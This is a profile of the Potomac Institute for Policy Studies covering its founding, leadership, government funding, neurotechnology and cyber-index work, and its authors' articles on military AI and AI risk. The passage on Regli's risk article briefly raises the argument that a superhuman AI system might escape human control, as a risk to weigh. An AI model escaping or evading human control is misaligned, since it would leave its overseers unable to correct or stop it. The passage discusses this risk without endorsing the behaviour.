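# The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies and its work on defense AI

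## Founding, leadership and government funding since 1994

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies is a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia, that advises the US government on science, technology and national security. It was founded in 1994 and had 49 employees in 2023, according to its profile in Cause IQ, a commercial database of nonprofits. It is not connected with the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank in Washington. Federal agencies, mainly the military services, supply nearly all of the Potomac Institute's income. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of its many interests, and most of what its people have published on AI has been signed articles in the Institute's journal, STEPS.

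The Potomac Institute's main business is contract work. Its *About us* page lists seven kinds of support for the federal government, among them strategic planning, program development, technology forecasting and "communications and outreach". The institute also hosts meetings, teaches courses and publishes reports and books. Its leaders like to call it a "think and 'do' tank", meaning that it helps agencies carry out recommendations as well as write them. A small permanent staff does this work together with senior fellows, outside affiliates and a Board of Regents, an advisory board made up largely of former officials, officers and executives.

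### The founding and the Office of Technology Assessment

Michael Swetnam led the Potomac Institute for its first 26 years. According to the Institute's biography of him, he "assisted in founding" it in 1994. He had served 24 years as an active and reserve Navy officer in cryptology. From 1986 to 1990 he worked on the staff of the Director of Central Intelligence, where he prepared the National Security Agency's budget and presented it to Congress. He then worked in industry at GTE and the Pacific-Sierra Research Corporation. Timothy Sample, a co-founder, was the Institute's first president and now sits on its Board of Regents. General Alfred Gray, who had finished his term as Commandant of the Marine Corps in 1991, was also there from the start.

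Another early backer, Fred Saalfeld, was technical director of the Office of Naval Research, which pays for much of the Navy's science. In a tribute that the Potomac Institute (2020) published after Saalfeld's death, Swetnam said that he "encouraged and supported the creation" of the Institute. Saalfeld had joined the Navy's research laboratory in 1962 and spent 40 years in the civil service, so he was probably still a Navy official at the time. The Navy later became one of the Institute's main customers.

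The Potomac Institute claims on its *Mission* page to carry on "the legacy" of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the agency that advised Congress on technology until 1995. Congress set up the OTA in 1972 to get early notice of the good and bad effects of new technology before it legislated. Over two decades, the agency produced about 750 assessments, background papers, case studies and other products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

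Legislators wanted the OTA because they distrusted the advice they were getting. Congress had few scientists of its own, while the president could draw on those across the executive agencies. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied for expert advice on the people who had thought up a program, "the very scientists who will spend the money". The OTA's design addressed that complaint. A board of members from both parties and both chambers oversaw it. Congressional committees requested the studies, and the agency released the finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*. Critics found the reports slow, costly or slanted, and argued in 1995 that other bodies already did the same work.

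The Institute already existed when the 104th Congress first met in January 1995. That Congress later voted to withdraw the money for the 143 full-time staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed on September 29, 1995 (Office of Technology Assessment, 1996). The common account that Swetnam and his colleagues founded the Institute shortly after the closure, to take over some of the OTA's functions, is therefore wrong.

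The mistaken claim that Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1994 seems to have started with the Potomac Institute itself. The Institute gave that date in an article for its twentieth anniversary, where it also described itself as a "replacement" for the OTA. The founders may have seen the cut coming, or they may have taken up the comparison afterwards. The article cites no document from 1994 that would show which.

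The same article later acknowledges, "Clearly, the Institute has not replaced the OTA". It makes the narrower and more believable claim that Institute staff carried out technology assessments for various parts of the government, reviewed "a couple" of the first assessments by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, and suggested improvements. If the OTA has a successor, it is the GAO. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 GAO technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, and in 2019 the GAO opened a science office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. Congress never repealed the law that set up the OTA. The House voted $6 million to revive the office in 2019, but the final budget left the money out.

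The Institute differs most from the OTA in who requests and pays for its work. The OTA existed so that Congress would not have to rely on executive agencies for technical advice, whereas the Institute depends on those agencies for its income. A study under contract goes first to the agency that ordered it, and the public may never see it. The Institute therefore provides a different service from the one Bartlett asked for, though this does not make its analysis bad.

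### Leaders and boards

Swetnam died in September 2020. In October the directors promoted Jennifer Buss, a biochemist, to chief executive and chose Gray as chairman of the board. Buss had joined the Institute in 2012 as a research fellow and risen to president. When she became president, HSToday carried Gray's comment that she had been "an adequate leader", which the announcement presented as his highest praise. In announcing her promotion to chief executive, the Potomac Institute quoted Gray calling her "responsible for the contracts we have today" and credited her with writing and winning dozens of proposals.

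Gray died in March 2024, and Buss now both runs the organization and chairs the board. Some online reference entries still list Swetnam as chairman and Gray as head of the Board of Regents.

The Potomac Institute's *Our Leadership* page lists five other members of the Board of Directors, which has legal control of the institute. Three of them held senior posts in the Defense Department. John Young was the department's top acquisition official. Alan Shaffer was deputy to a later acquisition chief until January 2021 and had earlier served twice as acting head of the department's research. Ted Glum ran the Defense Microelectronics Activity, which makes and replaces chips for weapons and intelligence systems, from 1996 to 2018. The other two members are consultants. Howard Schue works in the aerospace and defense industry, and Gary Sojka, a former Senate intelligence committee aide, is a partner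 in The Potomac Advocates, a Washington firm.

The Regents are a larger and more varied group. The Potomac Institute's *Board of Regents* page lists Mac Thornberry, a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee; Charles Bolden, a former head of NASA; Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation; and many retired generals. The Institute lists both NASA and the National Science Foundation as clients.

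Staff also move between the Institute and its customers. Robert Hummel, a computer vision specialist, joined the Institute in 2009. He had been a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. He then spent four years at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, under a federal law that allows such temporary assignments. He returned in 2020 as chief scientist, responsible for maintaining the scientific standard of everything the Institute publishes.

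### Where the money comes from

Tax filings give the best view of the Institute's finances, and ProPublica's *Potomac Institute For Policy Studies* draws on them for figures from 2011 to 2024. Revenue stayed between $9.5 million and $13.3 million from 2011 through 2023, peaking in 2022. It then fell 39%, from $11.9 million in 2023 to $7.2 million in 2024. The Institute lost about $1.3 million in 2023 and another $1 million in 2024, and its net assets shrank from $4.7 million to $2.5 million over those two years. The filings do not show why revenue fell.

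In 2024 about 91% of the institute's revenue, $6.55 million, came from "program services", the tax form's term for payment for work. Another 8.6% came from rent, and none came from gifts.

A published estimate breaks down the 2024 revenue by payer. The dollar amounts below are rough, calculated by multiplying each payer's share by the $6.55 million of program revenue.

| Payer | Share | Approximate amount |
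|---|---|---|
| NASA | 23% | $1.5 million |
| Air Force | 22% | $1.4 million |
| Space Force | 16% | $1.0 million |
| Navy | 14% | $0.9 million |
| Marine Corps | 4% | $0.3 million |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 4% | $0.3 million |
| US government, unspecified | 10% | $0.7 million |
| Small remainders | 5% | $0.3 million |

The five military lines add up to 60%, and NASA and the unspecified government money bring the federal share to 93%. The published shares total 98%, which could reflect rounding or a missing line. Rent made up 8.6% of all revenue, so unless a federal agency is also the tenant, the 93% must refer to contract income alone, because the two shares would otherwise total more than 100%. The table therefore uses program revenue as its base. On that reading, the government supplied roughly 85% of the Institute's total revenue that year.

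Some of the payers listed separately also belong to the same department. The Space Force is part of the Department of the Air Force, and the Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy. Counted by department, the Air Force supplied 38% and the Navy 18%, which makes NASA the second-largest customer, far behind the Air Force.

No newer figures for the whole organization have appeared, but OrangeSlices AI's *Contract Award*, a notice on a trade site that follows federal contracting, describes a six-month, $2,000,828 award to the Institute to support the office of the Space Force's top general. The contract, named "Project Yogurt", has a number from the fiscal 2025 series, and the award data show a single bidder. It is worth more than a quarter of the Institute's 2024 revenue and about twice what the Space Force seems to have paid the Institute that year. The Institute has so few large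 contracts that winning or losing one can substantially change its annual revenue.

The Marine Corps was once a steadier patron than its 4% suggests. The Center for Emerging Threats and Opportunities (CETO), an internal think tank for the Corps, began work in November 2000 at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory in Quantico, Virginia, at the direction of a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Institute staff supported CETO for nearly 25 years before the arrangement ended. Few think tanks work for that long inside the service they advise. The Institute's tie to Congress has tended to take this form, in which legislators want work done and a military service houses it.

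The Institute's direct work for Congress is harder to document. Swetnam sat on a technical advisory group to the Senate intelligence committee, where he advised on how the intelligence agencies should spend their research money. The Institute lists Congress and the White House first among its clients, but the list does not include the titles, dates or findings of its studies, or show whether anyone acted on them.

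### The claim to independence

The Institute lists "fierce independence" first among the values on its *Mission* page. It promises to remain independent of "any federal or state agency", to owe no special allegiance to any private concern, and always to separate fact from opinion. Swetnam similarly wanted the Institute to be "fiercely objective" and thought it could achieve this by keeping politics out of policy questions.

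The claim is true in a legal sense, since the Institute is a private charity with its own board and no agency owns it. It also has some practical protection, because NASA and several military services pay it and it could in principle survive angering one of them. But an agency can still influence the research it buys, because it chooses the question, sees the draft and decides whether to award another contract. A group that depends on repeated awards has good reason to avoid conclusions that would embarrass the people who make them, even if nobody orders it to. Nonpartisanship does not remove this pressure, which comes from a customer rather than a political party. The "do" in "think and 'do' tank" adds to the problem, because a group that recommends a program and hopes to help run it has a stake in the recommendation.

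In March 2026 the Potomac Institute featured a report on the Space Force, which is one of its funders. *Making Space* urges the service to build its systems around a mix of intelligence, civil, commercial and foreign capabilities. Readers should know that the Space Force pays the Institute, and how much, when they weigh this advice. Nothing ties the report to the Project Yogurt contract, though, and the advice may well be sound. It calls on the service to change rather than praising it.

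According to ProPublica's data, the Institute reported business dealings with insiders in its filings for 2013 to 2015 and for 2023 and 2024. The tax authorities require a charity to disclose any loan, grant or business deal involving its officers, directors, their relatives or companies they control. Such a disclosure does not prove wrongdoing, and ProPublica's summary does not name the parties or give the sums. The Institute also pays some of its directors. In 2024 Young received $30,000, Glum $29,625 and a third director, Lyle Cox, $48,000, while Sojka and Schue received nothing.

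Private gifts would make the Institute less dependent on government agencies. On its *Growing Our Impact* page, it invites donations for work including teaching policymakers about the responsible development and use of AI. The appeal has had little effect so far. From 2011 through 2024, the Institute reported $105,250 in contributions, compared with total revenue of about $156 million.

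## Neurotechnology, technology forecasting and cyber readiness before 2021

According to its *2020 Annual Report* (2020), the Potomac Institute puts all its profits into a public service mission, which includes "academic centers" that do their own research and often advise the government without charge. Under Swetnam the Institute became known for a center on neurotechnology, a forecasting group and an index of how prepared countries were for cyberattacks.

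### Neurotechnology and its military uses

Neurotechnology means tools that measure or change the activity of the brain and nervous system, such as scanners, drugs and implants that link a brain to a machine. The Institute's Center for Neurotechnology Studies followed the field until at least 2017. James Giordano, who writes on neuroscience and its ethics, directed the center and was the Institute's vice president for academic programs. Jennifer Buss, now the Institute's chief executive, later directed the center.

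The main study was the Potomac Institute's *Neurotechnology Futures Study*, which aimed to forecast the field's direction and plan how the government could speed its development. The Institute dates the study to 2007 in *The Center for Revolutionary Scientific Thought* and to 2013 on its *Publications* page. The earlier date is more likely, since academic writers cite the study as a 2007 work by Dennis McBride. The 2013 date may belong to a reissue. McBride, a retired Navy scientist, led the Institute for ten years according to NRx Pharmaceuticals' *Dennis McBride*, presumably as president under Swetnam.

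The study group concluded that neurotechnology could change society far more than computers had, and that federal money targeted at a few areas would bring this about sooner. Its roadmap had one track for basic research into how the brain and cognition work, and another for engineering tools and applications. The tools would help the scientists and also lead to products for medicine, the military and the public.

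The Institute then lobbied for a federal program along these lines. When President Obama proposed the BRAIN Initiative, a federal effort to build tools for understanding the brain, the Institute backed it in *The Future of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology* but called three additions essential: a roadmap, an office to coordinate the agencies, and a built-in program on ethical, legal and social issues. The Institute said it already had a roadmap. In 2014 Buss called for a larger National Neurotechnology Initiative under the National Science Foundation, the agency that had supplied the Institute's first funding. Federal support grew but has since fallen. Shen reported in *Neuroscience*, a Stanford University review, that the BRAIN Initiative's budget dropped from $680 million to $402 million in 2024.

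The Institute's statement on the BRAIN Initiative listed uses beyond medicine that would also appeal to militaries: faster training, new ways to control machines, and better alertness and focus. Giordano and Rachel Wurzman published a paper on "neuroweapons" in *Synesis*, another Institute journal. The Institute's summary of an interview with Giordano described possible neuroweapons ranging from drugs to brain-machine interfaces and implantable chips.

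Giordano and Wurzman's *Integrative Computational and Neurocognitive Science and Technology for Intelligence Operations* also proposed a new kind of intelligence work called NEURINT. Software would collect information about a person or group from many sources, including human informants and intercepted communications. Analysts would combine it with findings from brain science to predict what the targets intended to do, and to influence them. Because foreign leaders will not agree to brain scans, NEURINT would have to apply general findings about brains to one particular person, and it is not obvious how much that adds to an ordinary psychological profile. Giordano and Annett returned to the idea in July 2026, after the center had closed, in *NEURINT in the Age of Generative Agentic AI*, written for National Defense University. NEURINT is still described in the subtitle as "a proposed paradigm".

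The Institute's proposals on ethics were mostly procedural. It held a yearly conference on the ethical, legal and social issues of neuroscience, and Giordano chaired a workshop on the same issues at a research symposium in Albuquerque. At a 2014 seminar on enhancing the brain, speakers asked how to ensure that enhancements were rigorously tested, like medicines, rather than sold the way dietary supplements are. They also worried that regulation would slow the science. The Institute wrote in its summary of the futures study that the group had considered how to "mitigate" ethical concerns, but it named no use that a government should give up. This is a gap, because the Institute's own authors were proposing to use brain science to influence "target individuals".

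In its last known report, published in 2017, the center urged wider use of health data in neuroscience. By 2020 the Institute no longer listed it among its academic centers, and the forecasting group had taken over the center's policy work on neuroscience.

*Optimizing Cognitive Performance*, by Bob Gourley, took up the subject again in July 2025, on a much more modest scale. It asked how intelligence analysts could think better under pressure. Gourley was once chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency and now holds that job at OODA, a technology consulting company. He argued that AI tools meant to help analysts often add to their mental load. The tools spare them some handling of data but also give them more material to weigh, reconcile and argue over.

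Most of the advice in Gourley's *STEPS* article (2025) was ordinary. Hard thinking seems to cause a build-up of glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, in the parts of the brain that handle complex thought. The brain clears most of it during sleep, so analysts need seven to nine hours a night. Exercise and enough water also help attention and memory. Gourley was more guarded about devices that send magnetic pulses or weak currents through the scalp. Some studies have found better memory and faster learning, but people respond very differently, and researchers do not yet know how long the benefits last or whether repeated sessions are safe. He also warned that no credible research supports some of the most heavily advertised memory supplements.

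Gourley wanted the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, to run a single program for all of them, with flexible hours, gyms, nutritionists and doctors who know neuroscience. Agencies would also endorse medically approved enhancers and discourage unproven or illegal ones, a firmer position than the Institute took in its earlier summaries. The case for sleep and exercise is strong, but Gourley reported no experiment on analysts and no measure of whether their reports improved. He presented the claim that few of them eat well enough only as "reasonable to assume". The journal carries a disclaimer that its authors' views are not necessarily the Institute's.

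### Forecasting at CReST

The Institute opened the Center for Revolutionary Scientific Thought (CReST) in 2012, calling it a "think tank within the think tank". Its job was to spot developments in science and technology that could radically change society or national security, and to tell policymakers about them in time to act. It started with three permanent members: Swetnam, Robert Hummel and the chief of staff, Kathryn Schiller-Wurster. A few fellows joined them for a year at a time, and Buss was one of the earliest.

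CReST members made forecasts by reviewing research, meeting to discuss it and inviting outside scientists, including Nobel laureates, to a seminar series called Bold Ideas. They then wrote one-page notes, briefings and full reports on subjects including big data and "Threats to the Human Race". Fellows followed a course of readings in technology trends, history, policy and science fiction. In 2020 the group surveyed research on machine intelligence and discussed ubiquitous surveillance, genetic engineering and the future form of government. In its descriptions of this work, the Institute does not mention the group giving any forecast a date or a probability.

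CReST's accuracy cannot be judged because the Institute's public accounts of it include no forecast of a specific outcome by a specific date. The Institute nonetheless advertised an ability to think "far beyond" other forecasters, a claim that requires a track record.

Other parts of the Institute made more testable predictions. In August 2015 the neurotechnology center released *Trends in Neurotechnology*, which drew on published research, seminars and conversations with specialists. In announcing it, the Institute predicted that revolutions in the field would "soon influence every aspect of human life". That prediction was at best far too early. It gave no date, but ten years is a fair test of "soon", and Hensing and Schlecht (2025), in *Action Potentials*, a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, still described neurotechnology as a field that "has not yet received widespread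 attention", though they expected it to become critically important.

Institute staff made a better forecast in a contract study of food for long space missions. NASA needs food that keeps for five years on such missions, but its packaged meals last one to three. The staff studied whether crews could instead raise fish, combine fish with plants, grow animal cells or farm insects, and projected each method 10 and 20 years ahead. In 2020 they concluded that commercial systems for long-term food production in space were "at least a decade away", with the possible exception of fish farming as a supplement. This forecast is testable because it names a product and a period. A working commercial system before 2030 would refute it, but as of 2026 it is too early to judge.

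In its 2020 report, the Institute also predicted that computer chips would become more specialized, partly because of AI. They have, but the trend was already under way, and the Institute gave no date or quantity.

CReST may have mattered more for the people it trained than for its forecasts. By 2020 it had trained more than thirty fellows, most of them early-career scientists, and that year one of its first fellows became head of the Institute. It is unclear whether the group still meets. Hummel's biography on the author page for the 2025 issue of the Institute's journal still lists him as a member, but it may be out of date.

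### The Cyber Readiness Index

Melissa Hathaway advised two presidential administrations on cybersecurity before she became a senior fellow and Regent of the Institute. She released the first Cyber Readiness Index on November 10, 2013, through her own company, Hathaway Global Strategies. It assessed 35 countries in five areas. *Cyber Readiness Index 2.0* (Hathaway, Demchak and colleagues, 2015), which the Institute published in November 2015, extended the method to 125 countries and added diplomacy and defense to the areas assessed.

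The argument behind the index is economic. Governments were putting hospitals, banks and power grids online to raise growth, but few counted what the resulting theft and disruption would cost. Hathaway and colleagues called cyber insecurity "a tax on growth" and wanted national strategies to estimate the share of GDP at stake. Some of their figures should be read with care. They put the damage from a 2013 attack on South Korean banks at about $800 billion, which would be more than half of that country's yearly output, so they may have mistaken won for dollars.

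The 2015 version covers seven areas:

- national strategy
- incident response
- electronic crime and law enforcement
- information sharing
- investment in research and development
- diplomacy and trade
- defense and crisis response

Each area has at least ten indicators, more than seventy in all. Researchers look for evidence on each one, mainly in primary sources such as laws and official strategies, and choose one of three ratings. "Fully operational" requires enough evidence to observe and measure a mature activity. "Partially operational" covers policies, activities or funding that are immature or incomplete. The lowest rating is "insufficient evidence". The method has no weights or formula for a total score, so each country's result is a profile of strengths and gaps.

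Iceland shows how this works for defense. Until 2015 the interior ministry, the telecom regulator, the data protection authority and the police shared responsibility for cybersecurity informally. That year the government put all of it under the national police commissioner and stressed the role of NATO in its new strategy. A researcher would therefore find evidence for the indicator on a national cyber defense body outside the military, but none for the matching indicator on a military body, because Iceland has no army. The researcher would need separate evidence for the indicators on budgets and on exercises with companies and foreign partners. Hathaway and colleagues gave Iceland no rating in this discussion, but an arrangement only months old would fit their definition of "partially operational". They accepted that police or intelligence services can run national cyber defense, but did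 not explain how to score a country that needs only one of the two bodies on the indicator for the other.

The lowest rating causes a larger problem, because a capable but secretive state can look unprepared. The Cyber Readiness Index acknowledged that this rating can mean either that a government has done nothing or that it has kept its work secret.

Even an accurate profile would describe only a government's preparations. The researchers do not test networks, count break-ins or measure how quickly a hospital recovers from an attack. In December 2020, after news broke of a large intrusion into US agencies and companies, the Institute called the index "more crucial than ever". The intruders had succeeded even though, according to the index, the United States had set up a dedicated cyber command a decade earlier and updated its military cyber strategy five years earlier.

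Other indexes measure preparations too. The best-known point of comparison is the *Global Cybersecurity Index* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Governments submit information about themselves to the ITU, which checks it. Hathaway's team did its own research instead, which avoided relying on what officials chose to report but made the team dependent on what they had made public.

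The index project was supported by the ITU and the Organization of American States, which paid for or otherwise helped with the Spanish translation. In 2020 the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cyber skills, recommended and discussed seven tools, including the index. The index team also contributed to the second edition of an international guide to writing national cybersecurity strategies, according to *The Cyber Readiness Index Contributes To The Second Edition Of The Guide*, a press release reposted by SalesTechStar. None of this shows that a government changed a policy because of its profile in the index.

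By late 2020 the Institute said it had assessed more than 100 countries and produced 14 in-depth reports. An earlier list of nine published profiles included the United States, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia. Hathaway and colleagues had promised periodic updates to track each country's progress, but the Institute now lists the index under its past centers, where it is available in six languages, still in the 2015 version.

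## What the Institute's authors say about military AI

Most of the Institute's writing on AI appears in signed articles in STEPS, which Potomac Institute Press publishes after in-house review. The Institute lists seven issues from September 2021 to July 2025. Six of the 40 articles and essays in those issues are about AI, and none is mainly about autonomous weapons.

Robert Hummel, the Institute's chief scientist, wrote or co-wrote four of those six. He is also the journal's editor-in-chief, so his articles probably had less independent checking than they would have had at an outside journal. In a 2024 editor's note, he wrote that the ideas often come from seminars and members of the Board of Regents, and that he takes sole credit "only for the conveyance".

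### Early articles and thinking machines

AI first appeared in STEPS in its opening issue, dated 2014–2015, when Brian Barnett reviewed a series of novels by William Hertling in which an email program and a simple virus set off a disaster. Barnett wrote in the Potomac Institute's *Looking at the Edge of the Singularity* that the issues in the novels "could be much closer than they appear".

"Artificial Intelligence" (2015) is a one-paragraph Potomac Institute news item reporting that Navy Secretary Ray Mabus wanted robotics and AI throughout the fleet. It suggests three projects that might be ready for more autonomy: a carrier-launched drone, an underwater vehicle and an unmanned boat called Swarmboat. It does not discuss who would control any weapons they carried.

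Hummel's book on machine intelligence may never have been published. In 2026 the Potomac Institute still called it "forthcoming" and listed Hummel as the principal author. None of the six newest books on the Institute's *Research* page, which go back to 2016, is about AI.

In *Can Humans Think?* (2021), Hummel argued that no digital computer can think. In his example, a child who remembers that nine times nine is 81 is only looking up the answer, which he did not count as thinking, while a child who has forgotten it and works out 90 minus 9 is thinking a little. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, reads a symbol from a tape, looks up in a finite table what to do next, and repeats. Every ordinary computer is, for practical purposes, a Turing machine. Hummel reasoned that if lookup is not thinking, then no computer thinks, however complicated its program. He added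 that if a computer could imitate a person perfectly, humans could not think either. He left open whether the brain does something that a Turing machine cannot.

Hummel's argument fails on his own example, because a computer can also work out nine times nine as 90 minus 9 through a series of lookups. He could count this as thinking in a child but not in a machine only by assuming what he set out to prove. His practical advice that AI research should aim at applications that "augment or automate" human tasks still stands, because it does not depend on the argument.

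In the Potomac Institute's *Autonomous Vehicles*, from the same issue, Hummel warned that driverless cars might not be ready "any time soon", partly, he thought, because developers expected almost no help from roads or other vehicles. His warning was too pessimistic, as driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers on ordinary streets in several American cities within a few years.

### Screening for the abnormal

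*Is AI Ready to Help Win Wars?*, by Hummel and senior fellow Lois Hollan, is the fullest account of military AI in STEPS. The Potomac Institute published it in March 2024. It grew out of discussions with Lee Buchanan, a Regent, about using social media to get early warning of threats.

Hollan and Hummel first described a shortage of analysts. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, professionals and volunteers went through more than 13,000 videos. The investigative group Bellingcat used public material to trace Russia's part in the downing of flight MH17, and the Ukrainian company Molfar identified a missile factory near Moscow. People did most of this kind of work by hand. Analysts can look at only a fraction of the information that an agency might use. Hollan and Hummel listed six kinds: free public posts, tips, material for sale, commercial profiles of individuals, the government's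 own satellite collection, and stolen secrets.

The military already automates part of the job with automatic target recognition, software that identifies known objects such as tanks in sensor data. It finds only what engineers have described to it or trained it on, so it tends to miss new kinds of target. It also can't detect a propaganda campaign, which has no outline to match. More data also means more false alarms, and a person has to check each one. Hollan and Hummel thought too many false alarms made a recognition system "worthless".

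Hollan and Hummel proposed looking instead for scenes that are abnormal for their time and place, whatever objects they contain. Large language models made this seem feasible. A model that produces convincing text must have captured the statistics of normal text, and related methods do the same for images. Hollan and Hummel inferred that such a model could also pick out what is abnormal. Their example was tanks moving through a downtown where they do not usually go. Pictures, local posts and search queries would all look unusual at once, and the system would pass them to an analyst, who would decide what they meant.

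They gave no scoring rule, but the standard one is simple. A language model assigns a probability to each word, given the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability *p*(*x*) of a whole text *x*, and the anomaly score is

score(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*)

A word with a probability of one half adds 1 to the score, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10. Less probable text scores higher, and the software flags everything above a chosen threshold. For the tanks, the probability would also have to depend on location, since tanks are ordinary at an army base.

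Screening is difficult because important events are rare. Suppose a system screens a million items a day, ten of them matter, and it catches 99% of those. These numbers are invented for illustration, not taken from Hollan and Hummel.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | about 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 10 | 1% |
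| 0.01% | 100 | about 10 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |

With a 1% false-alarm rate and five minutes per alert, about 100 analysts would spend their whole working day finding ten items in a million. That is still much better than reading them all. For half the alerts to be true, the system could wrongly flag only one in 100,000 ordinary items, and raising the threshold that far would normally make it miss some of the ten.

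Hollan and Hummel's best answer is their plan to combine sources. If three independent streams of data each had a 1% false-alarm rate, requiring all three to agree would cut false alarms to one in a million, and the system would still catch 97% of real events. But the streams are not independent, because a military parade would appear in the photographs, the posts and the searches at the same time.

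Low probability is also an unreliable sign that something is abnormal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. That sequence scores 737, against about 971 for an ordinary one, so the software would rate it as the most normal result, but anyone watching would suspect a trick. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar failure in image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which were not in their training data. Hummel partly dealt with this in a later essay by also counting data as anomalous if they fit a pattern too closely, a test he wanted to use to expose fakes.

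The training plan has some of the same problems as target recognition. Hollan and Hummel wanted to keep unusual events out of the data used to define what is normal, and then use simulated anomalies to teach the system which ones matter. Someone has to think up those anomalies, so the system may again be best at finding what its designers expected. An enemy can also change what counts as normal. Before the October 1973 war, Egypt held so many exercises near the Suez Canal that Israeli intelligence mistook the real build-up for another exercise.

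The system also raises a privacy objection. Hollan and Hummel acknowledged that the New York police's network of cameras and sensors is controversial, as are the 80 "fusion centers" where federal, state and local agencies share information. They wrote that new data sources could improve security "without impinging civil rights", and that adversaries already use such sources against the United States. They did not explain how the system would protect anyone's rights. To model normal life, it would have to collect ordinary people's posts and searches, whether or not adversaries do the same.

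Hollan and Hummel gave AI this limited role partly because they believed the systems of the time could not reason beyond their training or adapt to new situations. That is not true of AI in late 2026. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The screening idea does not depend on the claim, since a statistical filter does not reason. But because of it, they dismissed the "virtual analysts" that others hoped for. A model that read the flagged items, compared them with other evidence and ranked them might remove many of the false alarms in the table. It would need testing on real events, because it could also discard a true warning for a plausible reason.

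Hollan and Hummel reported no experiment. They called for a joint government and industry program in which the government would supply much of the training data, and they warned that another country might build such a system first.

### Government data and the risks of AI

Hummel extended the idea to civilian agencies in *Government Opportunities for AI Technologies*, an opinion essay that the Institute published in December 2024. He wrote that the government collects huge amounts of data and that few experts ever look at most of it. A model of normal patterns could give early warning of disease outbreaks, supply shortages or international confrontations, and could help the Federal Reserve forecast the economy. People would still have to interpret the patterns.

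Hummel was more careful here about side effects. Keeping individuals anonymous would be a "particular challenge" for early-warning systems. A forger could also use a good detector of AI-generated fakes to improve the fakes until they passed, so he wanted to restrict access to such detectors and train them on more data than the forgers had.

Federal use of AI did grow quickly after Hummel's essay, though nothing connects the two. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. Many were for office work, but law enforcement accounted for 54% of the Justice Department's uses and 36% of the Department of Homeland Security's, so the privacy question is already a practical one.

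William Regli, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wrote the journal's one general article on AI risk, *Assessing the Risks of AI*, which the Potomac Institute published in July 2025. He helped lead a DARPA research office from 2014 to 2017 and advised the White House on AI risk in 2023–24. Unlike Hollan and Hummel, he accepted that AI systems "can reason about problems", but he still described them as machines for approximating functions.

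Regli argued that the risks of AI come from particular uses, not from AI itself. For each use, he would estimate how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be, then try to reduce one or the other. His military example was an armed drone that attacks the wrong target, which he considered "far more plausible" than sentient machines that set out to hurt people. Keeping a person in the decision, or requiring several checks before the weapon fires, would make the error less likely.

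He took his procedure from computer security: list the uses of a system, work out how each could go wrong, and find a remedy for each failure. For instance, someone could use a language model to overwhelm a federal agency with a million fake public comments, so agencies need ways to verify that commenters are human. Some remedies have little to do with AI, such as the daily withdrawal limits that banks already have, which also cap what a scammer with a cloned voice can steal.

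In the article, subtitled "Haven't We Been Here Before?", Regli argued that we largely have. Railroad failures led to signaling systems and time zones. Nuclear weapons production left behind the Hanford Site in Washington State, where the cleanup will take centuries and cost tens of billions of dollars. He wrote that people often could have predicted such side effects but ignored them until the harm was real. For AI, he pointed to electricity demand and the damage to copyright holders. He concluded that AI systems will inevitably fail and that engineers should build controls around the whole team of humans and machines. He also concluded that talk of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) distracts from present dangers.

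People who expect a catastrophe have a strong reply, which is that the railroad comparison assumes somebody is left to learn from the crash. If an AI system far more capable than humans escaped control, there might be no chance to add safeguards afterwards. Regli's own method multiplies likelihood by severity, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive would count as about eight million deaths. To dismiss that risk, he would have to show that the probability is minute, but he argued only that current systems lack the agency to pursue ill intent. Companies now run AI agents that work for hours with little supervision. This does not show that the agents mean harm, but it makes his reassurance weaker than it was in 2025.

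Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, also start from likelihood and severity, but include catastrophe in the assessment. They argue that AI's capabilities and potential for catastrophic harm are outpacing anyone's ability to assess the risks, and that current methods often depend on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. Part of this criticism applies to Regli's procedure, because it begins with a list of uses, and a general-purpose system will have uses that nobody thought to list. He admitted that some risks would be surprises, but offered no way to look for them.

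Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Defense Department's Joint AI Center, takes a position between the two. He doubts that AI is on course to cause human extinction, but concedes that this "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part" and supports precautions against the worst case. His comment appears in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Regli worried that attention to extreme risks would crowd out attention to ordinary ones, but he gave no evidence that it does. Shanahan's example suggests that a defense official can attend to both.

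### AI in the Institute's own plans

AI was not among the Institute's eight focus areas for 2024, but the Institute planned a Center for Technology Leadership and Security that would add AI and cyber to its work on semiconductors. In June 2026, an Institute page listed two centers, the Global Competition Project and the International Center for Terrorism Studies. The planned center appeared neither there nor among the past initiatives, so it may never have opened under that name. None of the six most recent reports on the same page was about AI. The newest AI item was "Measuring AI Performance", published in December 2025 in a series of short technology notes.

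## Technology competition with China since 2021

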